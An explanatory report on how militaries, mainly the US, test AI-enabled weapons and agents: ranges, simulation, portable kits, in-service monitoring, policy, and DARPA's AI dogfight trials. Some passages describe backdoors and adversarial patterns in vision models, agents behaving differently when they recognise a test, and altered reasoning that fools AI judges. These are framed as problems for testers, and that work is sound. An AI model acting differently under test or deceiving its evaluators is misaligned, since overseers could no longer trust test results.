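# Test ranges, reliability measures and testing expertise for military AI

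## How weapons are tested, and what AI changes

Test and evaluation is how armed forces find out during procurement what a weapon does before they depend on it. Testers fire it, fly it, jam it and have ordinary crews use it, then compare the results with the contract requirements and the needs of the mission. The process developed around aircraft, missiles and vehicles, whose designs change little between the last test and first use in combat.

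AI-enabled weapons fit that routine badly. The term covers weapons that rely partly on a trained model, and systems that do so to choose or guide the use of weapons. A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Some AI-enabled weapons are also autonomous, meaning that once activated, they can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Officials, legislators and researchers disagree about how to test such weapons and whether testing can be enough. Much of the argument concerns the United States, which publishes its testing rules in detail.

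### Three kinds of testing

The contractor first tests components and prototypes. Developmental testing runs throughout design, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. For an anti-ship missile, this includes checking that the motor produces the contracted thrust and that the seeker locks on at the contracted distance. The programme office buying the missile plans this work, and the service's own test centres do much of it. For the largest programmes under central oversight, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must also approve the plan. Engineers use the results to decide what to repair, and programme managers use them to decide whether the design is ready for the next stage.

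In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon in realistic conditions to see whether it can do its mission. Each service has a test agency for this, separate from the programme office. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a standing instruction to all the services, requires these agencies to test a version that represents what the factory will deliver, with trained operators, against the threats that intelligence agencies expect during the weapon's life. The Pentagon's testing office, led by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, chooses which programmes to oversee, monitors their tests and reports on them independently of the people who want to buy the weapon. The department cut the office's staff sharply in 2025. Officials consider the test results when deciding whether to begin full-rate production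 and whether to send the weapon to units.

In live-fire testing, testers fire real munitions at a vehicle, ship or aircraft to learn how well it and its crew survive, or fire a new weapon at realistic targets to learn how lethal it is. Service organisations conduct the shots and the Pentagon's testing office oversees them. Early shots can lead designers to change the armour or the warhead while changes are still cheap. Later shots inform the same production decision as operational testing.

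The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two phases that do not overlap, developmental testing and then operational testing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. An aircraft that passes both goes to the force, though the Air Force may not declare it fully capable until years later.

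Operational testers judge a weapon largely by its effectiveness and its suitability. An anti-ship missile, for example, is effective if a crew can use it to hit a ship that manoeuvres, jams and throws out decoys. It is suitable if a unit can store, load, maintain and use it with the people and spares the unit has. Reliability, one component of suitability, is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time or task under stated conditions. If the missile's reliability is 0.9 for a launch and a twenty-minute flight, about one missile in ten will break down during launch or flight. A perfectly reliable missile can still be ineffective, because it may hit a decoy every time.

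### What a test range provides

A test range is land, sea, air or electronic space that a military has set aside and instrumented for testing weapons. Ranges need room for stray missiles and falling debris. Safety staff close the area to outsiders, track everything that flies and can order a stray weapon destroyed. The range also supplies targets, such as old hulls, remote-controlled vehicles and target aircraft, and threat emitters, which are transmitters that imitate an enemy's radars and jammers and could not be used over a city. According to the National Academies, the Air Force's 412th Test Wing at Edwards, in California, flies about 90 aircraft on more than 7,400 missions a year, of which over 1,900 are test missions.

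The instruments on a test range include radars, cameras, position trackers and radio links from the weapon. They give testers ground truth, an independent record of what happened, against which to score the system's output. Without that record, testers couldn't tell which of the weapon's reports were wrong. If a weapon reports a tank at a particular place at 10:04, for example, testers can check the record and find that the object there was a fuel lorry.

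### Why a trained model upsets the routine

A small armed drone might carry a camera and a trained model that labels each vehicle in view as a tank, a lorry, a bus and so on. In one mode, the drone sends its labels to an operator, who picks the vehicle to attack. In another, it searches an area and attacks whatever it labels a tank. Testers can test the battery, motors and warhead much as they would those of a missile, but the model is harder to test.

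Developers supplied a large set of labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its output matched the labels. Nobody wrote down what makes a vehicle a tank. A conventional autopilot has a written design that testers can check the code against, and engineers can use physics to work out how the missile should behave between the conditions they tried. Testers can do neither with the drone's model. Its output may depend on the gun barrel, or on the churned mud that happened to surround most tanks in the training pictures, and a test on similar pictures would give the same good score either way. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the introduction to the same Air Force study, contrasts such models with a route planner, whose correctness testers can prove directly.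 The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), its manual on developmental testing, also lists the unknown performance of black-box components in untested scenarios among its main challenges.

Engineers normally count on nearby conditions giving nearby results. With a trained model that assumption can fail, and a little arithmetic shows why. The model computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose, as a simplification, that the lead of "tank" over "lorry" is a weighted sum of the brightness of 40,000 pixels:

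lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If someone shifts every pixel by a tiny amount e, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, the lead falls by e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). No single shift is visible, but all 40,000 of them reduce the lead. Random speckle rarely reduces it this much because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel out, so ordinary flights over a range will seldom expose the weakness. An enemy who searches for the right pattern might find it, although painting it on a moving vehicle is harder than editing a picture file.

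A larger problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Say the drone labels 98% of vehicles correctly in the open and 60% under camouflage netting. If 5% of the vehicles in the test are under netting, its overall score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 96%. The enemy has every reason to use more netting, and if it covers half of its vehicles, the score drops to 79% even though the drone has not changed. A score therefore means little without its operating conditions, meaning the stated range of places, weather, targets and enemy action in which the system is meant to work. The National Academies say that deployed models will encounter conditions their training data did not represent and will behave in ways nobody anticipated. The drone, for example, will still label a type of vehicle that was missing from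 its training pictures, and someone may fire because of that label.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on pictures of the new conditions. A missile's test results can stand for years because the missile stays the same, but retraining can change internal numbers throughout the drone's model, so an update that helps it label netted tanks may make it worse at labeling buses. After every update, testers therefore need to repeat earlier tests to check that everything that worked before still works, which is called regression testing. They also need recordings from the field, so the drone has to store what its camera saw in a form developers can use for training, and then get the data home. Commercial systems for this work are often designed for a fast, constant connection, which units near a front line are unlikely to have, so the National Academies expect that some retraining and retesting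 will have to happen in the field, under poor conditions.

Operators' reactions to the drone also complicate testing. An operator who has watched it label 95 vehicles correctly may stop looking closely at the screen and let wrong labels through. Another who sees two bad mistakes on the first day may ignore the drone from then on. A test of the model alone would reveal neither problem, so testers have to measure the operator and drone together, and measure them again when an update changes the pattern of mistakes. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that its models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are neither comprehensive nor mature.

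The National Academies concluded from problems like these that test processes with a clear line between developmental and operational phases were not designed for AI and fail when applied to it. The reasoning is sound, but it rested on little experience of buying AI through standard channels. When the committee wrote, the Air Force had acquired no modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified work. Of the 80 Air Force AI projects that government auditors counted in April 2021, 74 drew on research and development money. The National Academies also acknowledge that testers are not starting from scratch, because AI testing has much in common with older kinds of testing.

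### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic developmental and operational testing, however a weapon is procured and whether or not the Pentagon's testing office oversees it. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated against an adaptive enemy, keeps its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and is robust enough to keep failures few and their consequences small. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. After initial operational testing, further changes must be tested to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must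 monitor whether changes in the system or its surroundings call for more testing.

The drone falls under these testing rules in both of its modes. When an operator picks the individual vehicle, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, and a drone built with only that mode would need no special approval. When it hunts for tanks by itself, it counts as autonomous, even if it attacks only one model of tank, because the directive does not treat a type of vehicle as a specific target. Because the drone can hunt by itself, even if it does not always do so, three senior officials must approve it twice. They check that adequate test plans exist before formal development, and they check the test results before fielding. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from this review, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive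 the review for urgent military need, but the testing rules still apply.

The directive sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability itself, but makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing how they are set. Its definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, enemy jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has failed even if every part worked. Yet the duty to minimise failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that an earlier version required testing to "ensure" that systems worked properly, and that the current wording, "provide sufficient confidence", is softer. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee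 that a system will work properly, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The text may already have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The update was due within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year after that. A week after the order, before any revision had been published, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed revision would compress testing and raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths. *DoW Issuances*, the official list from the defence department, now renamed the Department of War, still gave the January 2023 version on 13 August. That is the latest confirmed version.

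### Four positions

Advocates of new testing capacity say AI-enabled weapons need their own test ranges, agreed measures of reliability and a permanent group of expert testers. Others would instead rely mainly on simulation, portable test equipment and data from weapons already in service. A third group wants to field weapons faster with less central testing, and to find and fix faults in use. Opponents of some autonomous weapons say no test could justify fielding them.

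## The case for test ranges built for AI-enabled weapons

Testers consider a missile or aircraft proven only when the production version has worked in realistic conditions against a realistic enemy. Advocates of new ranges want to apply the same rule to AI-enabled weapons, but they argue that American ranges cannot yet run such a test for a weapon that chooses its own route and targets. Without that test, they say, commanders must either send the weapon to units on the basis of laboratory scores and cautious demonstrations or leave it in storage because nobody trusts it. The National Academies committee that studied AI testing for the Air Force also worried that weapons would go unused. It concluded in 2023 that the service could not successfully bring AI into its systems unless it became much better at testing it. Advocates therefore argue that a good range gets weapons to units sooner,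 because testers find faults there that units would otherwise discover in battle.

### What three National Academies studies found

The evidence on ranges comes mainly from two linked studies that the Pentagon's testing office commissioned from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The unclassified one is *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021). Its committee of experts from the military, industry, universities and government read earlier studies, heard from officials and outside specialists at a two-day public workshop in January 2021, and made seven site visits, some of them virtual. The Department of Defense has more than 500 test and training ranges, of which 23 count as major facilities. Robert Behler, a former head of the testing office, told the committee that the range system dates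 from the Second World War and the years after it, and that its most significant updates came during the Cold War.

The committee found too little test capacity, ageing equipment and gaps in the ability to test advanced technologies. It also found encroachment, the pressure that other users put on a range's land and radio frequencies. The National Academies described testing how AI and autonomous systems perform in operations as an unresolved problem.

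The National Academies' *Conclusion and Summary of Recommendations by Actor*, the study's closing chapter, lists the committee's remedies. The committee recommended a joint programme to connect ranges, so that testers could follow an attack from the sensor that spots a target to the weapon that strikes it. It also recommended that the department protect the radio bands used in tests from sale to commercial users. It asked the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees range investment, to give priority to common standards, measurement methods and scenarios for AI and autonomous systems, and to plan for the use of allied countries' ranges.

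A second committee worked with Secret material and published only a summary, the National Academies' *Enabling DoD's Test Ranges and Infrastructure to Meet Threats and Operational Needs* (2022). Its core recommendation was a network of distant sites for live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment, people in simulators and wholly simulated forces. The committee reasoned that staging a full-scale battle with real equipment takes too much time and money, and that foreign intelligence services may watch.

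These studies are better evidence of what kinds of shortage exist than of how large they are. Seven visits cover a small part of a system of more than 500 ranges, and the department had no standard, comprehensive reporting on what its ranges could do. Many of the witnesses also ran or used the ranges that would receive the money. AI was one of many technologies considered, along with hypersonic missiles, lasers and satellites. The committees' published recommendations call for connecting and modernising existing ranges, not for building a separate one for AI.

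The 2023 study addressed a question from Air Force leaders about how to test AI under operational conditions. The committee found that projects so far had relied on improvised procedures, which were inconsistent and would not scale. The Air Force had no common infrastructure for testing autonomous systems, either alone or as part of a larger force. In 2022 it had set up a proving ground for autonomy, data and AI at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which the National Academies called "an encouraging first step". Much of the infrastructure the committee wanted was digital, though, such as computing power, data libraries and simulated environments. The committee also asked for a senior official with authority over AI testing across the service, and for a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would.

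Researchers usually score attacks on AI models using standard sets of pictures, which the committee found inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. That is a good reason to test outdoors. A pattern of small pixel changes that fools the vehicle-recognising drone in a picture file may fail when filmed from 300 metres away through dust and glare, and the surest way to find out is to paint the pattern on a hull and fly the drone over it. A range would help less against a backdoor, a response that an attacker plants during training and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger comes into the camera's view. The committee warned that testers may be unable to detect some backdoors before the trigger appears, and no range crew can set out every object that might be a trigger.

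### Keeping an autonomous weapon inside the range

In August 2023 the Pentagon's testing office released a report alongside an AI workshop it led. The office found that no test range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, and that proper testing needed capabilities that none of the national ranges had (DiNardo, 2024, *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems*, Inside Defense). Besides jammers and trackers, a range needs safety officers who can contain whatever the weapon does during such a test.

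Safety officers clear the ground that a weapon could reach if it went wrong. For an unguided rocket, they can calculate that area from the launch angle, the motor and the wind. An autonomous drone chooses its own route, so without some outside limit they have to assume that it could go anywhere within its battery range. A drone that can fly at 100 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes could come down anywhere within 33 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. No range manager will readily empty that much land for a small drone.

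A cut-off that works independently of the drone's model could stop the motor when the drone crosses a boundary. If tracking, command and response take three seconds in total, the drone covers about 83 metres before the motor stops. If it is flying at a height of 120 metres and glides five metres for every metre it falls, it then travels another 600 metres. A margin of 700 metres on every side would therefore be enough, and a test area five kilometres square would need about 41 square kilometres of cleared ground.

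That figure depends on a cut-off that works every time. The cut-off needs its own receiver, battery and position fix, because otherwise one fault could both send the drone astray and disable the cut-off. A test that jams the drone's radio and satellite navigation can also jam the cut-off. Engineers could make the cut-off stop the motor whenever it loses contact, but then the jamming could end the flight before testers saw how the drone responded to it. Reserving a frequency for the safety link is a better solution, provided that the drone's own radios stay off it and the range has a frequency to spare. This is one reason an AI range needs guaranteed spectrum as well as land.

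The testing office responded to the shortage by turning to portable test kits, which bring instruments to a site. Advocates of new ranges can reply that the site may still lack empty land, closed airspace or permission to jam signals.

### A day on an AI range

The testing office (DOT&E) has since set out in more detail what the ranges lack. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, it asked for lasting, continuously updated test environments for unmanned systems. These would have surrogates (stand-ins for other equipment, usually the enemy's) and safe spaces where several systems can operate together, with allocated radio frequencies and instruments that record effects on the mission. Most of the chapter concerns other weapons, and DOT&E does not report how many trials the shortages have delayed or spoiled. Still, its scattered requests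 add up to a fair specification for an AI range, and a day's trial of the vehicle-recognising drone shows what each item is for.

Range staff set out 60 worn-out tanks, lorries, buses and inflatable decoys, some under netting, across a mock village, a wood and some open ground. They use these instead of painted plywood because a trained model may depend on details that nobody thought to copy. For enemy air-defence vehicles, DOT&E asked for movable shells that reproduce the real vehicle's shape, reflectivity, coatings and camouflage, along with the decoys that enemy crews use. Targets for testing a tank-hunting drone need to be just as realistic.

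Each vehicle carries a tracker, and cameras on masts record what moved and when. The trackers' error must be smaller than the gaps between vehicles. If a lorry stands eight metres from a tank and the recorded positions can be ten metres out, testers cannot tell which one the drone labelled, and a wrong label may pass as a right one. DOT&E wants ranges to collect position and timing data from several sources, in the same way on every range and for every weapon, so that testers can reconstruct the ground truth.

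The morning's flights take place without interference and give a baseline. An operator watches the labels and picks the targets. At eleven, staff switch on the jammers. DOT&E asked for more numerous and varied radio emitters because a modern battlefield is crowded with signals and today's ranges do not reproduce that. It also wants mobile receivers beside the radars, radios and jammers to record what each one transmitted. If the drone loses track of a tank at 11:42, testers can use those recordings to tell whether jamming reached the drone or the model failed without interference.

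In the afternoon, the drone searches for targets by itself, carrying an inert warhead. It ignores two decoys, then dives at a bus. Testers log the choice and trigger the cut-off before impact, and a computer calculates what a live warhead would have done. The ranges already have a comparable system for air combat, called Open-Air Battle Shaping, which combines live aircraft and ground threats with modelled weapons in real time. DOT&E wants autonomous systems added to it. After a safety stop, however, testers can't tell whether the drone would have broken off its dive in the last second. If they count every stopped dive as a wrongful attack, they may make the drone look worse than it is. If they leave the stopped flights out, they will probably make it look better than it is. They need to decide how to count these flights before the first one takes place.

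Later, two drones fly together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned that groups of autonomous systems can have weaknesses that do not show when testers try one system alone. Both drones may attack the same tank and leave the one beside it untouched, or they may interfere with each other's radio signals. Testers would not find these problems on a range that can run only one system at a time.

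The testers need their results by evening. Conrad Grant, chief engineer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, told the 2021 committee that evaluators often have to analyse one day's data before choosing the next day's trials. If the drone's camera records 50 megabits a second, a 20-minute flight produces 7.5 gigabytes of video, and 40 flights produce 300 gigabytes. Transferring that over a 100-megabit connection takes almost seven hours, not counting footage from the range's own cameras. James Amato, of the Army's test command, told the National Academies that the ranges lacked the infrastructure to move data at the scale and speed that linked ranges would require. Joshua Marcuse, of Google, recalled an Army testing site where people had trouble keeping track of paper copies of results.

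A month later the developer delivers an update, and staff have to rebuild the same scene, with the vehicles in the same places and the jammers at the same settings. Otherwise they will not know whether a changed score comes from the model or the layout. They also need scenes that the developer has never seen. Every flight produces pictures of the range, and if developers retrain a model on those pictures, it can memorize the village and score higher there without performing any better elsewhere.

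A single site also limits testing to its own climate and terrain. A range in the Arizona desert tests the drone over dry ground in harsh light. Testers can report separate scores for open ground, netting and woodland, and a commander can weight them to suit the expected battle, but neither can derive a score for snow from those results. Advocates therefore have a better case for several modest sites in different climates than for one large site. A range, however well equipped, also doesn't determine what score a system needs to pass. The National Academies described deciding what requirements to test AI against as a fundamental and persistent challenge.

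Airspace matters less to this small drone than to larger autonomous aircraft. DOT&E reported that American and enemy systems need far more airspace than existing ranges have, and said the ranges need help negotiating for more with industry and the Federal Aviation Administration. A new range for large autonomous aircraft would face the same shortage, which money alone would not fix.

Some of what the advocates want, including common measures and a shared record of test results, has been achieved without a new range. In September 2026 the US military tested commercial counter-drone products in a month-long exercise, partly at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) reports comments on the exercise by Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs the military's task force on drone defence. Ross said that testers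 across the department now measure such products against common standards published earlier in the year, and that the task force stores all the data in one place so that it can compare products tested at different times. The exercise does not show whether a range would let an autonomous weapon operate freely.

### Closed networks for software agents

Some AI-enabled weapons exist only as software. In a software agent, a model carries out a task of many steps by operating other programs. An agent might gather sensor reports, match a target to an artillery battery and draft the order to fire. It can do harm by sending one message to the wrong place, so its test range needs to be a copy of the command network that carries realistic traffic but cannot send anything to the real systems.

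Military cyber units need something similar. DOT&E asked for ranges where they can practise among neutral and malicious traffic, and suggested testing on digital copies of their systems while the originals stay in use. For tests of an AI agent, the copy has to be convincing as well as sealed off from real networks, because an agent that can tell it is in a test may behave differently. These requirements conflict, since the easiest way to make a network convincing is to connect it to something real.

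### Cost and time

Advocates make a weaker case on cost. The 2023 committee said that AI testing needs much greater investment than earlier kinds of testing received, and told the Air Force to immediately update its analysis of the resources required. The only dollar figure in DOT&E's chapter on resources is unrelated to AI. It is the 530 million dollars that the Missile Defense Agency received in fiscal 2025 towards replacing two ageing ships that carry instruments for missile flight tests. The money pays for one new ship and partly funds its radar and a second ship.

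A drone range doesn't need equipment on that scale, but the ships show how expensive specialised range equipment can be and how slowly it arrives. The agency plans to have them fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031, and a drone's model could go through dozens of versions in that time. Equipment designed around the faults of one version would be out of date on delivery, so it is safer to buy things that will outlast any model, such as land, frequencies and trackers. Jammers are also a sensible purchase if staff can reprogram them quickly, as DOT&E asked for in equipment that imitates enemy air defences.

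How the department pays for ranges affects how much testing it gets. In slides for a public briefing, the National Academies (2021) proposed a working capital fund to pay for operating, maintaining and modernising the ranges, with a rate board to control costs. Such a fund normally runs on payments from its customers. The committee also wanted the department to relax its spending targets during the first two years of a modernisation programme, because the usual targets do not match how fast such projects spend money.

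Charging users the full cost of a range can discourage retesting, a particular problem for AI because models may be updated often. Suppose a modest range costs 20 million dollars a year to staff and maintain. It would have to charge 100,000 dollars a day if users booked 200 days a year, and 400,000 if they booked only 50. A small company that updates its model every month would then have a strong reason to skip the retest. If the department wants regular regression testing, it will have to pay the fixed costs itself and charge users only for what each trial adds, such as fuel and broken targets.

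## The case for simulation, portable equipment and testing in service

People who would spend new money on something other than fixed ranges point first to the construction backlog at existing American test sites. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary, put the unfunded backlog at about 6.5 billion dollars in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). At the Pentagon's recent spending rate of a little over 100 million dollars a year, clearing it would take about 65 years. New ranges for AI would join that backlog. The board wants the ranges modernised, but it concluded that the Pentagon also needed a different approach, with more testing on computers, more automation and steady collection of data from weapons in service.

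Testers can also cover many combinations of conditions much faster in a simulator than on a range. Flying the vehicle-recognising drone once in every combination of six kinds of terrain, five light levels, four kinds of weather, ten types of vehicle, five degrees of camouflage and four jamming settings would take 24,000 flights. At 40 flights a day, a range would need 600 days, and a developer making monthly updates would replace the model about 20 times in that period. By contrast, Shield AI, a company that writes software to fly military aircraft, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that its AI pilots complete millions of simulated dogfights a day.

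The board found that digital tools will complement live testing without replacing it, and under US law an assessment based only on computer models or simulation does not count as operational testing. The board and advocates of new ranges disagree about how many live flights testers need and what those flights are for.

### From stored pictures to the field

Under this approach, testers put a weapon through a series of tests that become more realistic and harder to repeat. They start by running the drone's model on labelled recordings that its developers have never seen. Once the recordings are labelled, the test costs almost nothing and takes minutes, so testers can repeat it after every update. It shows which vehicles the model confuses and whether an update has made it worse at something it could already do. However, a recording does not change when the drone turns, so the test cannot show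 whether a wrong label early in a flight would have sent the drone away from a tank.

A simulator closes that loop. The drone's full software flies through an artificial landscape, and what the camera sees next depends on where the drone went. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, testers then connect the real flight computer to the simulated world, which catches timing faults that don't appear on a desktop computer. A model that labels a frame in 50 milliseconds on a desktop might take 400 milliseconds on the drone's small, hot processor, and at 100 kilometres an hour the drone covers 11 metres in those 400 milliseconds. A simulator cannot reveal the effects of anything its builders left out. The board adds that developers lack a structured way to track how uncertain each part of a simulation is, which makes it hard to say how far to trust the whole.

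Simulation can also cost more than a physical test. In the shock trials of the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, the Navy set off explosives near the hull. The board reports that a simulated assessment would have cost about three times as much. A simulator costs a lot to build but little to run again, so it saves money when testers use it many times. If a good one for the drone cost 12 million dollars and saved half a million in live flights at each update, it would pay for itself after 24 updates, or two years of monthly releases. The Navy had no such series of repeat tests over which to spread the cost of simulating its carrier.

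In live, virtual and constructive testing, a real drone might fly over an empty field while a computer adds simulated tanks to its video and an operator works with it from a simulator elsewhere. Testers can present the drone with 40 air-defence vehicles without owning any. They also learn how the real airframe, radio and operator behave together, which a pure simulation only estimates. But a programmer chose the dust, glare and shadows on the simulated tanks, so the method provides weak evidence about the camera and the model that processes its images.

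The most developed American facility of this type, the Joint Simulation Environment, was built for the F-35 fighter and has no live component. Pilots sit in cockpits that run the jet's own flight software and fight enemy defences that intelligence agencies helped to model. To check the simulator, testers used it to repeat missions that real F-35s had flown and compared the results. The Air Force's operational test agency accredited it for the F-35's initial operational testing. The method is sound, and developers of AI-enabled weapons could copy it. But the department needs the simulator mainly for battles its ranges cannot stage, such as one against dense modern air defences, and it has no real flights of those battles to compare with the simulated ones.

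Live trials can reveal faults that nobody thought to model, but each flight is expensive and covers one set of conditions. The board expects physical tests to become a smaller share of the work as systems grow more complex, with testers using them to check results at selected points. After fielding, monitoring shows how a system performs in conditions the enemy chooses. The flights cost testers nothing extra because units are flying anyway, but somebody must store, send and label the recordings. Unlike the earlier stages, monitoring may reveal a fault only after it has caused harm, such as a drone hitting a bus.

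A chain like this depends on good simulators, and programmes often build their own. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of terrain, friendly forces and enemy threats. Programmes would stop paying for the same work twice, and testers could compare products more easily. But sharing a simulator also spreads its errors. If every simulated tank has an unusually sharp shadow, every contractor's model may learn to identify tanks by that shadow, and all of them will score well in a government test that uses the same simulated tanks. Testers can guard against this by withholding a second simulator, or at least a set of scenes, from contractors' training.

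### Taking the equipment to the unit

The Pentagon's testing office has turned to portable kits, and one for the small drone might hold vehicle trackers, two camera masts, a jammer and a computer for scoring. Testers could take it to a snowy training area in January and a dry one in July, so that the results would not all come from one climate.

Portable equipment can also turn ordinary weapons into test equipment. In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced that an AI agent was controlling a standard F-16 fighter in flight tests. Engineers had fitted the jet with a kit that connects to its flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The Air Force has converted a group of F-16s this way, whereas earlier AI flights depended on a one-of-a-kind research jet. The Defense Science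 Board also recommends using uncrewed aircraft and satellites to collect test data that ranges have traditionally gathered from fixed stations.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, suggested training some members of combat units to test AI and giving them a patch to show it. AI updates may arrive within hours or days, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, and a unit at war cannot send each one back to a central facility. Such a tester could run an update on a few hundred stored clips, fly it three times against known vehicles and reject it if it did worse than the old version. This would catch gross faults but would be a poor way to find rare ones. The tester might also feel pressure to approve the update, because the commander would want it immediately.

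### Testing after the weapon is fielded

The Defense Science Board's main complaint is that formal testing usually ends with operational testing, although crews go on learning what a weapon can do for years. The Board wants new weapons to report their own status and performance, and it wants a central store for data from training and operations. It also wants automated tests, because people cannot test a complex system in every condition it may face. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) broadly agrees. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and treats testing as a continuous activity that begins before a programme formally exists.

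How continuous testing must be depends on how fast the system has to change. In the board's view, a model that recognises major combat vehicles may not need regular updates, and today's test methods are generally adequate for it. Systems for countering roadside bombs had to change within days or hours because the enemy kept adapting, so the board would have software run the tests and a person review the overall results. Some electronic-warfare systems will have to adapt during the fight, too fast for any person to check. For those, the board wants testers to check fixed limits on inputs and outputs beforehand, and the system to alert operators when it receives data unlike its training data.

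The board's judgement about vehicle recognition looks optimistic. Armies replace tanks slowly, but a crew can put up new netting in an afternoon, and in the earlier example more netting cut the drone's score from 96% to 79%.

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes requiring companies to run their models on standard military benchmarks, which are shared tasks and measures, before winning a contract. The Pentagon would repeat the benchmarks after fielding to catch models whose performance had drifted. The memo proposes adding 10 million dollars to an existing 10 million, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on how often to retest.

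The plan works only if the benchmark changes too. An unchanged model that gives a fixed answer to each picture will score the same on the same pictures every month, even if the enemy has put up more netting. Someone has to add new pictures from the field and label them correctly, which means finding out what was under the netting. A fielded system rarely supplies this ground truth by itself.

Software agents are harder to test because they can change without an update. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked what such testing could establish. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and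 NATO ones, and identified each practice's assumptions about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen specialists found through personal contacts. They did not test any agents, so their conclusions are predictions about where existing methods will fail. They note that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

Test results can stop being valid even when nobody has declared a change to the system. After six weeks of tracking ships, an agent that keeps notes between sessions may respond to a radar report differently from the way it did on its first day, though nobody has changed the software. Parts that pass separately may also behave differently together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced it less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

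The paper concludes that some evidence can only come from service. In one method it discusses, testers keep a frozen copy of the agent as officials approved it and feed the copy a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. If the two begin to answer differently, testers know that the agent's accumulated memory has changed its behaviour, though they still have to find out which answer is right. The paper also recommends that approval to field an agent should expire under stated conditions, with a named owner for whatever remains uncertain.

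Laboratory tests of language models have another weakness, which is that some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested. Automated scoring can also be unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite work on AI judges that read an agent's record and decide whether it did well. Changing the agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testers who want software to do most of the checking will therefore have to test that software first.

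### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The best public evidence on whether simulated results carry over to real aircraft comes from Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme that began in 2019. Developers have little choice but to train air-combat agents in simulation, because data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains. DARPA started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which teams' AI agents flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one close combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the teams, describes an agent that learned by trial and error and switched between separate policies for different parts of a fight.

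In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent's developers had not yet trained it to obey the rules that keep pilots safe. This gave it an advantage it would not have in a real aircraft, so it won at a different task from the one the agents would later have to perform.

In December 2022 four teams loaded their AI agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. With a safety pilot on board, the agents flew the jet against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, which combined live and constructive testing. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, without saying what they were or how large. DARPA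 said it saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft.

The teams made 21 flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). That month, the X-62A fought an F-16 with a human pilot, first defending, then attacking, then meeting it nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Officials did not say who won, but the safety pilots never had to take over in these dogfights.

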